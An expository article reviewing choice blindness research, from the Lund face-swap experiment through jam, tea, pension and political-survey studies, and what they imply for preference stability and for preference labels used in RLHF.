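# Choice blindness, attitude reversal and the stability of human preferences

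## What choice blindness is, and what it means for a preference to be stable

Choice blindness is the tendency of people to accept the opposite of a choice they just made, or an opinion they just gave, as their own when someone secretly switches the two. They often give reasons for the switched choice or opinion as well. The name comes from a 2005 experiment by psychologists at Lund University in Sweden. The effect bears on the assumption, made in much of economics and psychology and more recently in the training of AI systems, that people have settled preferences which their choices and answers simply reveal.

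In a trial of the original experiment, an experimenter showed a man photographs of two young women and asked which face he found more attractive. The man pointed to one. The experimenter turned the pictures face down, slided one over to him and, once he had picked it up, asked why he had chosen it. He said that she was radiant, that he would rather have approached her at a bar than the other woman, and that he liked her earrings, but the woman he had pointed to wore no earrings. Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion* recounts this exchange and explains the trick. The experimenter had hidden a second card, showing the opposite face, behind each photograph. The visible photographs had black backs, which made them almost invisible when they lay face down on the black tabletop, and the man picked up the hidden card instead. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) report in *Failure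 to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* that the switch took about two seconds.

In a manipulated trial, the experimenters secretly switch the participant's choice or answer. Detection is concurrent if the participant reports or corrects the switch as it happens, and retrospective if they say only afterwards, under questioning, that something had seemed wrong. A trial is accepted if the participant does not correct the switched answer. Choice blindness means accepting as one's own an outcome or answer opposite to the one just given, without reporting the mismatch. Despite the word "blindness", a participant in an accepted trial may have noticed the switch and kept quiet, out of politeness or because they doubted their own eyes. Distinguishing such covert detection from a real failure to notice requires further measurement.

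The remark about the earrings is a case of confabulation, which means sincerely giving reasons that cannot be the real reasons for what one did. Confabulation is rarely this easy to identify. "She has a nice face" would fit either photograph, so Johansson and colleagues treat a report as certain confabulation only when it mentions a feature unique to the swapped face. A man who saw the switch and bluffed about the earrings would not be confabulating, because he would not be sincere.

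Attitude reversal is choice blindness for opinions, in which a person endorses or argues for the opposite of the view they just stated. The separate term is useful because preferences and attitudes differ. A preference ranks options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats it as a subjective comparison, such as "this person prefers X to Y". An attitude evaluates one thing or one claim, as when someone thinks a tax is unfair. A voter may prefer one of two candidates while disliking both. An experimenter can reverse a choice between two photographs by handing over the rejected one, but an attitude leaves no rejected option, so the experimenter has to reverse the claim or the rating instead.

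Strict preference is also asymmetric, which makes the photograph trial puzzling. If A ≻ B (A is preferred to B), then B ≻ A is false, so the man cannot prefer each woman to the other at the same time. If he is sincere and had a preference to begin with, either he is mistaken about which face he chose, or his preference changed between when he pointed and when he explained, and he didn't notice. The earrings cannot explain his original choice in either case, but if his preference changed, they might be an honest reason for what he prefers now.

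### The source of the name

The term "choice blindness" adapts an older one, "change blindness", which is the failure to notice a change in a visual scene, even a large one, when something masks the moment it happens. A change ordinarily produces a flicker or a movement that draws the eye. When a blink, a film cut or a passing arm hides that signal, people are poor at spotting what is different. In-Mind's *It’s your choice!*, a popular account, gives the common explanation that people attend to the features that matter to them at the time and have only a crude picture of everything else.

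If that explanation is right, blindness should be unlikely in choice, because the face a person has just picked presumably matters to them at that moment. But in *From Change Blindness to Choice Blindness*, Johansson, Hall and Sikström (2008) noted that very few experiments had examined how a picture's importance to the viewer affects the detection of changes, so they introduced choice.

In 2005, Johansson and colleagues left open whether choice blindness and change blindness share one mechanism. The usual explanations of change blindness are that the viewer never took in the first picture properly, forgot it, overwrote it with the new one, or failed to compare the two. They thought any of these might also explain choice blindness, but that all of them fit poorly with the usual idea of a choice, in which a person forms an intention from the features of the options and then checks the outcome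 against it. Someone who chooses between two faces on their looks would seem to have to take in those looks. This objection has some force, but perhaps less than it seems, because a passing overall impression may be enough to choose a face but too thin to recognise it by two seconds later.

### Four claims about stability

It is tempting to conclude straight away that people's preferences are unstable. But the sentence "people have stable preferences" runs together at least four claims, and they need names:

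1. Repeatability: a person who meets the same question again later, with nothing relevant having happened in between, gives the same answer.
2. Invariance: different ways of asking for the same preference agree.
3. Recognition: people know their own past answer when they meet it, and know when an answer is not theirs.
4. Resistance: false feedback, meaning wrong information about what a person chose or answered earlier, does not change that person's next answer.

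Any of these can fail while the others hold. Suppose a woman ticks dark or light roast on her office's monthly coffee form, and a colleague reads her choice back before placing the order. She ticks dark all winter and light from April on because her taste has changed, so repeatability fails. But in April she would also pay more for the light roast, she remembers what she ticked in winter, and she would not be swayed if the colleague misread her choice.

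Suppose instead that she ticks dark every month but names a higher price for the light whenever the colleague asks what each bag is worth to her. She gives the same two answers every time, remembers both, and doesn't change either when it is misread, so her preference fails only on invariance.

Suppose instead that she ticks "dark", the colleague reads out "light", and she nods and says that the light tastes fresher. The next month she ticks "dark" as always, and she would also pay more for it. Her only mistake was failing to recognise that the answer read out was not hers.

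A case in which only resistance fails is harder to construct. Suppose the colleague reads out "light", she objects that she ticked dark, and the colleague corrects the form. But the mistake makes her wonder about the light roast, and next month she prefers it, however she is asked. She would have kept ticking dark if the colleague had read the form correctly.

Repeatability is the claim people most readily give up over long periods, since appetites change with age, hunger and habit. But the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker defended a version of it in 1977. They argued that much of what looks like a change of preference, including addiction and fashion, comes from changes in prices, income and information, while the underlying preferences stay the same. On their view, a person who chooses differently the second time is facing a different question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy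 questions whether changes in belief can account for every case.

Invariance matters most to the theory of rational choice. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic distinguishes description invariance, which means that a preference does not depend on how the options are described, from procedure invariance, which means that it does not depend on the method used to elicit it, such as a choice, a price or a rating. Economists commonly model a person as maximising utility, a number representing how much the person values an option. If equivalent questions produce different orderings of the options, no single set of utilities fits the person's answers.

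*Choice Blindness*, the Lund group's summary of its own work, describes the general plan of the experiments, which is to create a mismatch between what people intended and what they get, measure whether they notice it, and see whether it affects what they do afterwards. This tests unprompted recognition, because nobody has warned the participants to expect a switch. Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most people would have spotted the switches at once in a task openly about detecting them. A person can therefore fail to recognise an answer unprompted and still be able to recognise it on request. The 2008 study, *From Change Blindness to Choice Blindness*, came closer to testing recognition on request, with a memory task after the choices.

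Testing whether a preference resists change requires a further round of questions, which the follow-up experiments include. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2014) asked whether the reversals carry over into future choices and ratings. A trial in which someone accepts the swapped option as their own choice cannot alone show this, what they would have said a month later without interference, or whether the prices they put on the options would have matched their choice. A coffee drinker who accepts the wrong roast but then chooses dark again has a preference by most ordinary standards, so concluding that she had no real preference because she missed the swap requires further argument.

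### Where an answer comes from

A stated preference is what a person reports when asked, and a revealed preference is what an observer infers from the person's choices. Under the simplest rule of inference in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if a person picks X from a set of options that also contains Y, we infer that X is at least as good as Y for that person. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice, which would have let economists avoid referring to states of mind.

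The rule gives a consistent ordering only if the choices are consistent with one another. According to the weak axiom of revealed preference, someone who picks X when Y is available must not pick Y and reject X from another set containing both. People can break this axiom without being fickle. A visitor stays at a friend's house for tea rather than going home, but on the next visit the friend offers tea or cocaine, and the visitor goes home because the added option has changed what they expect of the evening.

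In the photograph trial, the man reveals one preference by pointing and states the opposite one when he explains his choice. A strict follower of Samuelson could take the pointing as the measure of his preference and treat the explanation as one more piece of behaviour. Anyone who thinks of a preference as a state of mind has a harder job, because they must count both the pointing and the explanation as evidence of that state and find a way to decide between them.

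The other distinction is between stored and constructed preferences. A stored preference exists before anyone asks about it, and the person's answer reports it. A person forms a constructed preference while answering, so it depends on how the question is asked. Slovic illustrates the difference with Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler's story of three baseball umpires explaining how they rule on pitches. One calls them as he sees them, meaning that values exist, like body temperature, and people report them with some error. Another calls them as they are, as though people knew their values the way they know the multiplication table. The third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them", which is the view Slovic favours.

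Many people have no ranking of two options until someone asks for one. In some cases a little reflection would uncover a single ranking, while in others several rankings would be acceptable and nothing yet determines which one the person will adopt. A choice between two strangers' faces may well be of the second kind, but a political question that someone has argued about for years probably is not.

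A constructed preference can still be stable. Someone who constructs an answer in the same way each time will tend to reach the same answer. *Constructing Stable Preferences*, an article on consumer choice, describes how buyers' preferences consolidate as they gain experience, so that the range of what they will accept varies less. A stored preference, meanwhile, may change over time or be forgotten. Construction mainly threatens invariance, because a differently worded question can lead a person to base the answer on different considerations.

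### Learning from preferences

Systems that learn from preferences use answers like these as data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models, a person reads two candidate answers to the same query and picks the better one, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. Developers use many of these recorded judgements, called preference labels, to train a reward model, which scores each output by how much people would prefer it. They then adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, argues that this procedure treats annotators, framings and contexts as interchangeable, so that one judgement per pair is enough. This assumes invariance and also that different people agree. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025)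 notes that the designers of reinforcement learning also assumed repeatability, in the form of stable rewards, whereas human preferences drift. It matters which of the four claims is true because the remedies differ. If repeatability fails, labels go out of date and developers can collect new ones. If invariance fails, new labels gathered in the same way will have the same bias. If recognition fails, asking annotators to confirm or explain their recorded answers is a poor way to catch errors in the record. If resistance fails, a system that gives people a wrong account of what they chose may later learn a preference that it helped to produce.

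## Who notices a swapped face, jam or tea, and how the others explain it

How often people miss a switch depends on what counts as noticing and on whether one counts switches or people. Both questions arise in the 2005 face experiment and in the later studies that borrowed its design.

### The face experiment

Johansson and colleagues recruited 120 people, some of them students, for what they described as a study of choice and facial attractiveness. Each participant looked at 15 pairs of greyscale photographs of women and pointed to the more attractive face in each. The experimenter asked for reasons after the three manipulated trials (the 7th, 10th and 14th pairs) and, for comparison, after three ordinary ones. Participants knew they would have to explain some of their choices, but not which ones.

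A close-up magician, Peter Rosengren, helped to develop the double-card trick. *Choice Blindness*, Petter Johansson's doctoral thesis, explains that the experimenter slid the hidden card across, kept the front card under a sleeve, and then raked it back into a hidden compartment at the end of the table. Two participants saw through the trick because the experimenter performed it badly, and the researchers excluded them. The other 118 went through 354 switches in total.

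The researchers gave different groups two seconds, five seconds or unlimited time to look at each pair. They also varied between groups whether the switched pairs came from a set of fairly similar faces or a set of dissimilar ones. Independent raters gave the similar set an average of 5.7 and the dissimilar set 3.4 on a scale from 1 (very dissimilar) to 10 (very similar).

The researchers recorded a concurrent detection if a participant gave any indication during the switch, however vague, that something had gone wrong. To find retrospective detections, an interviewer asked participants what they thought of the experiment, whether they had found anything odd about it, and whether they had noticed anything strange about the pictures. The interviewer then explained the trick and asked whether they had noticed anything like it. Those who said yes sorted through their chosen photographs and picked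 out the ones they thought had been switched. If they picked a switched photograph along with some that hadn't been switched, the researchers counted it as a possible retrospective detection.

This way of counting is generous, because someone who claims to have noticed the trick after learning about it may be mistaken, or may pick the right photograph by luck. If the interview had stopped at the question about anything odd, there would have been only one retrospective detection in the whole experiment. The count could still miss people who noticed and never admitted it, although Johansson told Jarrett (2005), for the news item *Why did I do that?*, that the interviews suggested people had not been afraid to say so.

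Participants detected 46 of the 354 face switches (13%) as they happened, and no more than 26% when all forms of detection are counted. People given five seconds did no better than people given two, but those who took as long as they liked noticed more. Even with unlimited time and dissimilar faces, participants detected no more than 27% of the switches as they happened. Across all the groups, the similarity of the two faces made no difference to detection.

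Time pressure is a poor explanation for most of the misses. The great majority of people in the two-second groups said they had had enough time, and their choices were distributed like those of people who chose at leisure. The result for similarity is harder to explain, because a person with a hazy memory of a face should find a lookalike easier to accept. Perhaps the similarity ratings were a poor guide to the task, since the raters judged two faces as a pair, while participants had to compare the face in hand with one they had last seen a couple of seconds earlier.

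People also overestimated their ability to notice a switch. The interviewer described the experiment as a hypothetical one to participants who had not yet voiced any suspicion, and asked whether they would notice such a switch. Of those who had missed every switch, 84% said they would.

### Counting switches and counting people

A detection rate of 13% per switch does not mean that 13% of people noticed something, since each person had three chances. If every switch had an independent 13% chance of detection, the proportion of people with at least one detection would be

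1 − (1 − 0.13)³ = 1 − 0.87³ ≈ 0.34,

or about 34%. The same data could therefore support the statement that people miss seven switches in eight and the statement that a third of people notice.

But the switches are not independent. The 46 detections could have come from as few as 16 people, nearly all of whom caught all three switches, or as many as 46 who caught one each, so between 14% and 39% of people noticed anything at the time. The true figure is probably below 34%, because some people are more observant than others and anyone who catches one switch starts to look out for more, which concentrates the detections in fewer people.

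In one of the group's earlier experiments, described in the supplement to Johansson and colleagues' paper, participants moved a cursor on a computer screen towards the face they preferred. On the way, the cursor crossed a coloured square that made the whole screen flash for a twentieth of a second. On manipulated trials, the flash helped to hide the two faces swapping places. Twenty-two people went through five swaps each and detected 32% of them. If detections had been independent, only about three of the 22 would have missed all five (0.68⁵ ≈ 0.15), but nine did.

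The researchers wanted to study choices people make when they have no reason to be on guard, so they also calculated detection rates after discarding every trial that followed a person's first detection. In the screen experiment, this lowered the detection rate from 32% to 20%. It also lowered the rate in the card experiment, but the conclusions about time and similarity did not change.

The correction introduces its own bias because it drops later trials from people who notice a switch but keeps them from people who don't, which gives less observant participants more weight in the remaining data. Counting only each person's first switch, or switching only one choice per person, would avoid both this bias and the problem the correction was meant to fix.

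### What people said about faces they had rejected

Johansson and colleagues tested whether people explain a switched choice differently from a real one, as they should if they are uneasy about the wrong face or have nothing to say in its favour. Raters compared transcripts of both kinds without knowing which were which. The explanations of switched choices were about as long as the others (38 characters on average, against 33), contained no more laughter and were no more likely to be empty. The raters also scored emotion, detail and certainty from 1 to 5 and found no differences. The average scores were near the middle of the scale, so the similarity is unlikely to be due only to a lack of effort. After a switch, people did more often reflect on their own choice, typically to question their motives, but such comments appeared in only 5% of those explanations.

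Other raters compared the explanations of switched choices with the faces, and the researchers sorted the explanations into eight categories, ranging from confabulation to truthful report. The category at one extreme, "specific confabulation", covers remarks like the one about the earrings. The category at the other extreme covers reports that fit only the original choice, as when a person holding a photograph of a solemn woman says they chose her because she smiled. The researchers used these two categories only when all the raters agreed.

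The categories in between are harder to interpret. Unusually detailed or emotional reports, such as "I simply love this girl", are the closest to specific confabulation, followed by remarks that would suit almost any face, expressions of uncertainty, and reflections on the choice itself. The researchers place emotional reports close to confabulation because strong feeling for a rejected face is a more serious mismatch. But we can't tell from the enthusiasm alone which of the two faces produced it.

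Perhaps the strangest group said they had chosen a face for its smile while holding a photograph of someone who wasn't smiling. They still remembered part of their original reason, so poor memory for the first face cannot fully explain why they didn't object. They seem never to have compared what they remembered with the photograph.

### Could ordinary explanations be invented too?

Johansson and colleagues thought that explaining a switched choice came naturally to most people. On their "radical reading" of this result, people may routinely confabulate reasons for their real choices too, and the claim that they report their reasons truthfully is the one that needs proof. The argument is that at least some explanations of switched choices are confabulated and explanations of real choices look just like them, so the same process probably produces both.

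*Choice Blindness* includes a 2006 study in which the group looked harder for differences between explanations of real and switched choices. Eighty people judged 15 pairs of faces for four seconds each, and detected 27.5% of the switches. Some participants gave their reasons without further encouragement, in about 20 words on average. The experimenter encouraged others to talk for up to a minute by nodding and asking what else they had thought of, which produced about 97 words. After removing detected switches and faulty recordings, the researchers had 228 explanations of real choices and 163 of switched ones.

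They compared these on about 30 measures, including pauses, hedges such as "perhaps", the number of different words, and pronouns, which earlier research had linked to lying. Two measures differed, and only in the long explanations. After a switch, people used slightly fewer nouns (7.8% of their words, against 8.9%) and fewer positive adjectives (3.7%, against 4.7%). Neither difference appeared in the 2005 transcripts. With 30 measures applied to both short and long explanations, chance alone would produce about three such results at the usual 5% threshold.

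The researchers also used latent semantic analysis, which places texts in a mathematical space based on which words tend to occur together. They found no difference between explanations of real and switched choices, although the technique did separate men's explanations from women's. It can therefore detect some differences, but any difference between true and invented reasons could be much smaller than the one between the sexes. *Choice Blindness* acknowledges that failing to find a difference cannot prove there is none.

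Even if the two kinds of explanation were identical on every measure, the radical reading would not follow, because length, confidence and detail don't show whether an explanation is true. "She has nice eyes" could be the real reason on an ordinary trial and a false one after a switch, and it would get the same score both times. Someone who generally likes big eyes might also report that taste correctly after a switch, if the other woman has big eyes too. The researchers reply that people cannot all have been reporting their original reasons, because many explanations fit the swapped face so well. That is convincing when an explanation mentions a feature that only the swapped face has, but such cases tell us little about the vaguer explanations.

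An experiment on pensions provides evidence against the radical reading. In *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, McLaughlin and Somerville (2013) had people assemble portfolios of investment funds, secretly replaced one fund, and asked them to explain their selections. Raters assessed 115 explanations from people who had not noticed the swap. In 62%, the person described the fund they had originally chosen, and in 20% they gave details that contradicted that choice. One person, who had picked a low-risk fund of American and European bonds, praised the boom in Asia. The remaining 18% were too general, incoherent or empty to classify.

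The raters were told to be cautious about calling anything a confabulation, so 20% is probably an underestimate. Still, if people simply made up reasons from whatever was in front of them, far fewer should have described a fund that was no longer there. Portfolios may differ from faces here, because a fund's written description supplies reasons in words. And an accurate description of a fund does not prove that the features a person mentions made them choose it.

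### Nisbett and Wilson's stockings

An experimenter has to know what caused a choice to tell whether the stated reason was the real one. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson tried to do this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), which *Choice Blindness* discusses at length. They argued that people have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes, and that they explain their behaviour using general ideas about what would plausibly cause it.

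In one study, shoppers compared four pairs of stockings and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked why, they talked about the quality or texture of the fabric, and none mentioned position.

The study shows that position affected the group, but not which shoppers it affected. A woman who chose the right-hand pair might have chosen it wherever it lay. Critics also objected that choosing between identical stockings is a strange task, and that in most of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments people gave their reasons minutes or hours later, by which time they might have forgotten them.

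The face experiment avoids these difficulties. The experimenters know which face each person pointed to, so they can show that a particular person's explanation is wrong, and the person gives it within seconds of choosing. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who defended the use of verbal reports in psychology, held that people can accurately recall their thoughts immediately after a task lasting less than five to ten seconds. *Choice Blindness* presents the swapped faces as a challenge to this view. The challenge is weaker than it seems, because a person who answers "why did you choose her?" is giving a justification, which need not describe what they thought while choosing.

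Nisbett and Wilson also had an advantage that the Lund group gave up, because they knew one real influence on the choices and could see that people left it out. Nobody knows why participants in the face experiment chose the faces they did, so nobody can check their explanations on ordinary trials. How often people confabulate about choices they really made therefore remains unknown. The swapped faces do show that someone can give a fluent and confident reason for a choice they did not make.

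### Jam and tea in a supermarket

Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, used the method on 180 customers, aged 16 to 80, at a supermarket in Lund. They posed as consultants checking the quality of the shop's jam and tea. For the trick, they glued pairs of small containers together, bottom to bottom, and wrapped paper around the join. Each pair looked like one jar but had a lid at each end and a different jam in each half.

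A shopper tasted the first jam, and while one experimenter asked for a rating, the other closed the jar and turned it upside down. The same thing happened with the second jam. The shopper then said which they preferred, tasted from that jar again and explained the choice, but the jar now gave them the jam they had rejected. The procedure for tea was the same, except that people smelled it.

Each shopper compared one pair of jams and one pair of teas, and the experimenters switched only one of the pairs. The detection rate per switch is therefore also the rate per person, and no earlier switch could have made anyone suspicious. With jam, 14.4% of people noticed the switch immediately, and another 6.2% said afterwards that they had noticed. With tea, the figures were 13.8% and 6.9%.

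The researchers also counted people who remarked that the second sample was somehow different, perhaps stronger or sweeter, without realising that it was the wrong one. This looser category accounted for 12.4% of the jam switches and 11.5% of the tea switches, and raised the totals from about 21% for both to 33.3% for jam and 32.2% for tea.

One objection is that the shoppers could not tell the products apart. Hall and colleagues answer that they left out the most similar pairs, for which hardly anyone noticed the swap in pilot tests, and that shoppers rated the two samples as easy to distinguish (7.3 out of 10 for jam, 8.0 for tea). These ratings are weaker evidence than they appear, because people who say that two jams are easy to distinguish may be as overconfident as the participants in the face experiment who were sure they would notice a switch. A better check would be to give the same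 shoppers an unlabelled spoonful and ask which of the two jams it was.

Unlike with the faces, people noticed swaps of both jam and tea more often with the least similar of the three pairs than with the most similar. The least similar pairs were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit for jam, and mango and Pernod, an aniseed spirit, for tea. Even with flavours this different, no more than a fifth of people noticed at once, and fewer than half noticed by any measure.

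### Pensions and other choices

The pension experiment tested a more consequential kind of decision, although the money was imaginary. McLaughlin and Somerville gave 98 people in Ireland brochures from invented pension companies, each offering ten to twelve funds. For each company, participants chose three to six funds and divided their contributions among them, which took nearly five minutes on average. They then saw the portfolio on a screen. The experimenters had replaced one fund in the second portfolio with another of similar risk, and one fund in the fourth with another of clearly different risk. The experiment ended as soon as a participant noticed.

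Participants detected 24.5% of the similar replacements and 33.8% of the dissimilar ones, but the people who caught the similar replacement never saw the dissimilar one. If we assume they would all have caught that one too, the detection rate for dissimilar replacements rises to 50%, and the rate for both kinds together rises from 28.5% to 37.2%. The percentages imply that 24 people caught the similar replacement and 25 of the other 74 caught the dissimilar one, so about half of the participants noticed a switch.

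The table compares these results with those of the card experiments and the group's early computer experiments. Its figures include all forms of detection, without the correction for earlier detections.

| Source | What the experimenters switched | People | Switches detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues | Abstract patterns on a screen | 20 | 19% |
| Johansson and colleagues | Women's faces on cards | 118 | at most 26% |
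| *Choice Blindness* | Women's faces on cards, four seconds per pair | 80 | 27.5% |
| Johansson and colleagues | Women's faces on a screen | 22 | 32% |
| Johansson and colleagues | Men's faces on a screen | 18 | 37% |
| Hall and colleagues | Smell of tea | about 90 | 32.2% |
| Hall and colleagues | Taste of jam | about 90 | 33.3% |
| McLaughlin and Somerville | One fund in a pension portfolio | 98 | 28.5% to 37.2% |

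The rates are surprisingly close for such different tasks, but they do not measure quite the same thing, because the jam and tea figures include people who only remarked on a change in taste or smell. Some of the samples are also tiny. In the experiment with men's faces, the researchers tracked participants' eyes and confirmed that they looked at the pictures both before and after choosing, so those who missed the switch had not simply looked away.

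Researchers have also applied the method to touch (Steenfeldt-Kristensen and Thornton, 2013) and to people's reports of psychiatric symptoms. McLaughlin and Somerville write that studies up to 2013 consistently found that only 20 to 35% of participants noticed. In the face and pension experiments, however, figures of that size are the percentage of switches that were noticed. The percentage of participants who notice a switch can be much higher, as it was in the pension experiment.

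### What makes people more likely to notice

More time seems to help people notice a switch. In the face experiment, people who could look for as long as they liked caught more switches. In the pension experiment, each extra minute a person spent on a portfolio was associated with a 4-percentage-point higher chance of detection. Each additional correct answer on a short financial quiz was associated with an 8-point higher chance, and each additional fund in the portfolio with a 6-point lower chance.

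The pension results are suggestive at best. Participants decided how long to spend and how many funds to pick, so those who took longer may simply have been more careful people. The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which count only effects in the predicted direction. With ordinary two-tailed tests, only the effect of time would be significant at the 5% level. People who already had a pension were 25 percentage points less likely to notice, which fits poorly with the idea that familiarity protects against choice blindness. McLaughlin and Somerville suggest that these people may have been less interested in the task.

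Scores on a five-question memory quiz about the task did not reliably predict who noticed. The quiz tested general memory of the task, so it is only a rough check on whether people had forgotten the fund in question.

People must be more likely to notice a switch once the choice is important enough. Hall and colleagues accept that anyone would notice if a minister switched the person they were marrying. They tried to raise the stakes by promising half of the shoppers the jam or tea they chose as a gift, and expected these shoppers to pay closer attention. The gift made no difference with jam, and with tea the shoppers who expected a gift detected fewer of the switches (19.6%) than those who did not (46.3%).

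The researchers suggest that the gift may have made people less willing to complain, or that people without a gift may have reported changes they had not really noticed. They think the second explanation is more likely, because someone who is about to take the tea home has a reason to be truthful. Either way, the gift affected what people were willing to report, so the detection rate partly measures that willingness.

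## Reversed answers on moral and political surveys

People might miss a switched face or jam because the choice doesn't matter much to them. James Moore and Patrick Haggard raised this objection in a 2006 commentary on the Lund group's work. They doubted that anyone cares deeply whether a face is attractive, and suggested that moral decisions would be a more convincing test because people should be less prone to confabulate about them. Strandberg (2020), in *The malleability of political attitudes*, a doctoral thesis from Lund, describes how the group set out to run such a test. They needed a questionnaire whose wording would change after someone filled it in. They tried tiny magnets, vanishing ink and a marker hidden in a fake thumb before adapting an old stage trick in which a participant's written note turns into one that reads "out to lunch".

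### The glued slip

For *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) gave the questionnaire to 160 people, aged 17 to 69, whom they approached in a park. Each person rated twelve statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"), with 5 as neutral. For 81 people, the statements were general principles, for instance that an action can be permissible even if it might harm the innocent. The other 79 rated statements that applied such principles to issues then being debated in the Swedish media, such as prostitution and the sheltering of immigrants who faced deportation.

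The statements filled two pages on a clipboard. On the first page, a lightly glued slip of paper carried the original statements and covered reversed versions. When participants folded this page over the back of the clipboard to reach the second one, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue there and came off the page. The experimenter then asked them to turn back, read out three of their answers from the first page and explain them. Two of the three statements now had the opposite meaning, but the participants' ratings beside them had not changed.

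Suppose a woman opposes government surveillance. She reads that large-scale surveillance of e-mail and internet traffic "ought to be forbidden" as a means of combating crime and terrorism, and rates her agreement as an 8. When she turns back to the page, the statement now reads "ought to be permitted", so her 8 puts her in favour of surveillance. The experimenter checks that she has understood ("so you do agree that...?") and asks for her reasons.

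An 8 for "permitted" amounts to a 2 for "forbidden". Reversing a statement therefore has the same effect as changing a rating r to 10 − r, which moves it by

|r − (10 − r)| = 2|r − 5|

points. The woman's opinion moves six points, and a neutral 5 doesn't move at all. The researchers discarded 36 of the 320 reversals because the original answer was neutral, and another 13 because the trick failed.

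Some of the other pairs were less exact opposites. One principle was that protecting citizens' personal integrity is more important than promoting their welfare, and the reversed version put welfare first. Someone who thinks the two matter equally can disagree with both versions. Similarly, someone who thinks sheltering illegal immigrants is morally neutral can deny both that it is "deplorable" and that it is "commendable". Such people could accept the reversal without contradicting themselves, but this probably explains few of the acceptances, because people corrected all of the statements at similar rates.

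### How many people objected

Hall and colleagues counted a reversal as corrected if the participant detected it at the time or afterwards. They counted later detections generously, as in the face experiment.

| Statements | Concurrent detection | Retrospective detection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral principles | 33.8% | 10.6% | 44.4% |
| Current issues | 48.6% | 1.4% | 50.0% |

The paper is inconsistent about these figures. Its text gives retrospective detection of reversed principles as 8%, but its table gives 10.6%. The table's overall row lists 41.3% concurrent and 4.4% retrospective detection, which add up to 45.7%, not the 47.2% shown as the total. The 10.6% is the better figure to use because it fits the 44.4% total for principles, and the average of 44.4% and 50.0% is exactly 47.2%. The overall retrospective figure is therefore probably about 6%, not 4.4%.

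People detected about 41% of the reversed opinions as they happened, compared with 13% of the switched faces. Moore and Haggard were right that moral decisions are harder to switch, but participants still accepted more than half of the reversals, and 69% of participants accepted at least one. Almost nobody suspected a trick. Those who objected assumed that they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale.

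People accepted reversals of strong opinions as well as mild ones. Their original ratings on these trials averaged 2.8 on one side of the scale and 7.2 on the other, so the average reversal moved an opinion by 4.4 points on a scale from 1 to 9. When people had chosen 1 or 9, the strongest answers available, they left 31.4% of the reversals uncorrected, although their answers had changed from complete agreement to complete disagreement or the other way round.

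### What people argued

A participant might accept a reversal because they read carelessly. Only one word changes, from "forbidden" to "permitted", and someone who remembers the original statement might see what they expect to see. But a person who misread the statement would go on to defend their original opinion.

Hall and colleagues removed the experimenter's words and any explicit mention of how the participant had answered from transcripts of the explanations, then gave them to three raters. The raters guessed each speaker's position on the nine-point scale without knowing which statements had been changed. For unaltered statements, their guesses correlated with the participants' ratings at r = 0.59. For accepted reversals, they correlated at r = 0.71 with the position the participant appeared to hold after the switch. So people argued for the other side and matched the strength of their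 argument to the rating on the page. Someone whose 9 had in effect become a 1 made a more extreme case than someone whose 6 had become a 4.

The researchers classed an explanation as a reversal only if all three raters placed it on the opposite side from the original answer. By this standard, 53% of participants argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. They made up roughly three quarters of those who accepted a reversed answer, and careless reading cannot explain their arguments.

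Strandberg describes a man in a later experiment who had agreed, at 85 on a scale from 0 to 100, that downloading copyrighted material for personal use should be legal. The researchers changed his answer to 10. He said that opposing it might seem strange, as he downloaded things all the time, but that downloading felt wrong when he thought of the people in the entertainment industry who lost income because of him. He ended by saying he felt "very split". His reasons cannot explain the 85, so if he was sincere, he was confabulating about his answer. But he may well have already been worried about other people's income. Many moral questions have good arguments on both sides, and a person who has thought about them will know some of each.

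Lars Hall also interpreted the results charitably, telling Scientific American that he did not feel the group had exposed or fooled people, and that the experiment had shown how open and flexible they can be. The arguments alone cannot settle whether an attitude that someone reverses so easily was ever real.

### An election survey in Sweden

People who argue for an opinion they don't hold might also act on it. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) examined whether altering people's survey answers could affect how they intended to vote. They ran the experiment in Malmö and Lund during the final stretch of the 2010 Swedish general election campaign, in which a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens faced a conservative one. They excluded people who had already voted or did not plan to.

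Participants first marked their voting intention on a 100 mm line that ran from certain support for one coalition to certain support for the other, with "undecided" in the middle. They then rated their agreement with 12 statements on which the coalitions disagreed, for example that petrol taxes should rise or that the wealth tax should return. Media outlets were publishing similar "election compasses" at the time.

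The experimenter watched each of the 113 people in the manipulated group fill in the form and secretly prepared a matching glue-backed strip of answers that favoured the other coalition. When the participant returned the form, the experimenter placed a notebook over it, and the strip stuck to the page over the original answers. This method changed the ratings, whereas the moral survey changed the statements. The experimenters altered an average of 6.8 answers per person and moved each by an average of 35.7 mm.

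The experimenter then asked participants for their reasons. They each explained about four altered answers and corrected 0.9 of them on average, or 22%. Of the participants, 47% corrected none and 53% corrected between one and four. Only one woman suspected that someone had tampered with her form.

Next, the experimenter laid a red and blue transparent sheet over the form and counted with the participant how many answers favoured each coalition. For 92% of the manipulated group, the total favoured the side opposite to their stated intention, and all of them endorsed it as their own. This result is less dramatic than it sounds, because anyone who believes the answers on the form are theirs has to accept the total. The total also included about three altered answers per person that the participant had never had to explain.

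Finally, participants marked their voting intention again. In the manipulated group, it moved an average of 15.9 mm towards the coalition the altered score favoured. The control group of 47 people went through the same steps with their real answers, and their voting intention moved an average of 1.7 mm towards the coalition their real score favoured. The effect was also larger for people with more lopsided scores, so a right-wing voter with ten left-wing answers out of twelve tended to move further than one with seven.

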